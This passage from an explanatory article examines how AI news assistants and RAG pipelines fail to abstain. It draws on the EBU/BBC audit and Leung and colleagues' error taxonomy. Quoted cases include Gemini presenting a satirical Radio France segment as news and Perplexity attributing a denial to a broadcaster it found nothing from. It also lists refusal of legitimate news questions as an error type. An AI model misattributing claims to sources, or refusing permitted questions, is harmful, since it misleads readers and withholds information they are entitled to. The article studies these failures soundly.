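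No audit here gives a rate of false refusals. The BBC/EBU toolkit that accompanies the study lists "Refusal to answer legitimate news questions" as a type of error, but the researchers excluded refusals before grading. They do describe related mistakes. Asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini wrongly rejected the question's premise as "a misconception", although two astronauts had spent about nine months on the space station instead of eight days. Perplexity claimed that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had nothing on why people hate Tesla, but RTP had published articles about it.

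The graders had a stake in the results, because broadcasters compete with these assistants for readers and want more control over how their work is used. Project teams reduced the risk of unfair marking by checking the evidence for every significant problem. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes a Polish replication from January 2026 with similar results.

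The products have since changed. ChatGPT's free version had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 when the report came out. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure in July 2026, more than a year after the broadcasters collected the answers.

### A comedy programme used as evidence

One of the EBU's cases shows how much an auditor can reconstruct. On 4 June 2025, a tester at Radio France asked Gemini, in French, whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and began the prompt with an instruction to use Radio France's material.

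Gemini's answer cited a satirical Radio France segment, "Charline Explodes the Facts", as its main source. It attributed to the segment the claim that Musk "allegedly gave a Nazi salute", and it quoted a lewd joke about his right arm as if it described the event. The answer did not identify the source as a comedy programme.

The link beside the claim led to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of this information. Gemini also changed the wording of a quotation from the segment. For a claim about Musk's appeal to extremists, it cited a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled *Le Monde* article, so a reader could not have used these sources to check the answer.

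Gemini probably had some text from the segment, because its quotation is close to Radio France's transcript. The cause is otherwise unclear. The search may have returned only the satire, perhaps because the prompt asked for Radio France's material, or it may also have returned proper news reports that the model did not use. If the text came without a description of the programme, only the jokes would have indicated that it was satire.

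In any case, describing the gesture and reporting the main interpretations would have been better than refusing, because the gesture was public and its meaning disputed. If the search found only the satire, the model should have searched again or told the reader that it had found nothing else.

When asked whether people should worry about bird flu, Copilot replied that "A vaccine trial is underway in Oxford" and cited a genuine BBC news report from 2006, which was then almost 20 years old. Again, we cannot tell from the reply whether the model's input included the date.

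Even a correct link does not prove that the model used the linked source. NPR cites a study by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis that found about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources.

### Failure to abstain inside a RAG pipeline

Researchers who build their own system can inspect every step. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built one modelled on those in industry. It has four stages, which split documents into chunks, retrieve some of the chunks, reorder them and pass on the top ones, and generate an answer with a language model. The paper classifies 16 types of error across these stages, including "abstention failure". Leung and colleagues argue that work focused on hallucination, including the 2025 study of AI legal research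 tools by Magesh and colleagues, misses other ways in which RAG can fail.

Their example of an abstention failure is a question about how much Green Fields Co. had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising. The system answered that the company "did not raise any funds in December 2018", when it should have said it could not answer. It had treated missing information as proof that the company had raised nothing.

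Perplexity made the same mistake in the EBU study. It found nothing about Musk's gesture on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he "did not use the Nazi salute". This is a missed refusal, even though the answer looks cautious, because it attributes to the broadcaster a claim that Perplexity did not find on the site.

On 3,108 English questions, a language model marked 832 of the system's answers as wrong. The automatic classifier named abstention failure as the main type for only 6 of them, or 0.7%. That figure is much too low as an estimate of missed refusals, because the classification files many of them elsewhere. In each of these examples, the correct reply was also "unable to answer":

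| Type of error | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks too large | What system does CleanCo use to safeguard assets and ensure financial accuracy? | Its risk management framework |
| Irrelevant chunks ranked highly | On which stock exchange does Retail Emporium trade? | The New York Stock Exchange, because some chunks mentioned New York |
| Overreliance on parametric knowledge | What were Artistic Creations' total liabilities at the end of 2019? | $85 million, from a calculation of its own |

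The classifier first checks whether the generator received enough of the relevant text. If not, it assigns the error to an earlier stage, even if the model could have avoided the error by declining. It assigned 560 of the 832 errors this way. Some were missed refusals, but others were needless non-answers. In one, the system replied that the documents did not specify which platform Sunrise Holidays had introduced. The documents called it an online booking platform, but document splitting had cut off that sentence, so the generator was right to decline given the text it received.

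Assigning each error to the earliest stage that failed makes sense for developers, because an answer is usually more useful than a justified refusal. When Leung and colleagues split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more chunks to the generator, total errors fell from 832 to 534. All of the improvement came from the stages before the generator. Errors assigned to the generator rose slightly, from 272 to 288, and abstention failures went from 6 to 5.

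Finding the cause of an error was difficult even with access to every step. The classifier agreed with human annotators about the responsible stage in 57.8% of 377 confirmed errors, and about the specific error type in 40.3%. An outside auditor has only the answer and perhaps some links, so confident claims about whether the search or the model was at fault are doubtful.

Companies could measure missed and false refusals by saving the text that reached the model along with each answer. Reviewers could then judge whether the text was sufficient to answer the query, as Joren and colleagues did with their test questions, and count the two kinds of error separately. A random sample of ordinary queries would also show how often the retrieved text is flawed, which developers need to know to decide how readily a product should refuse.
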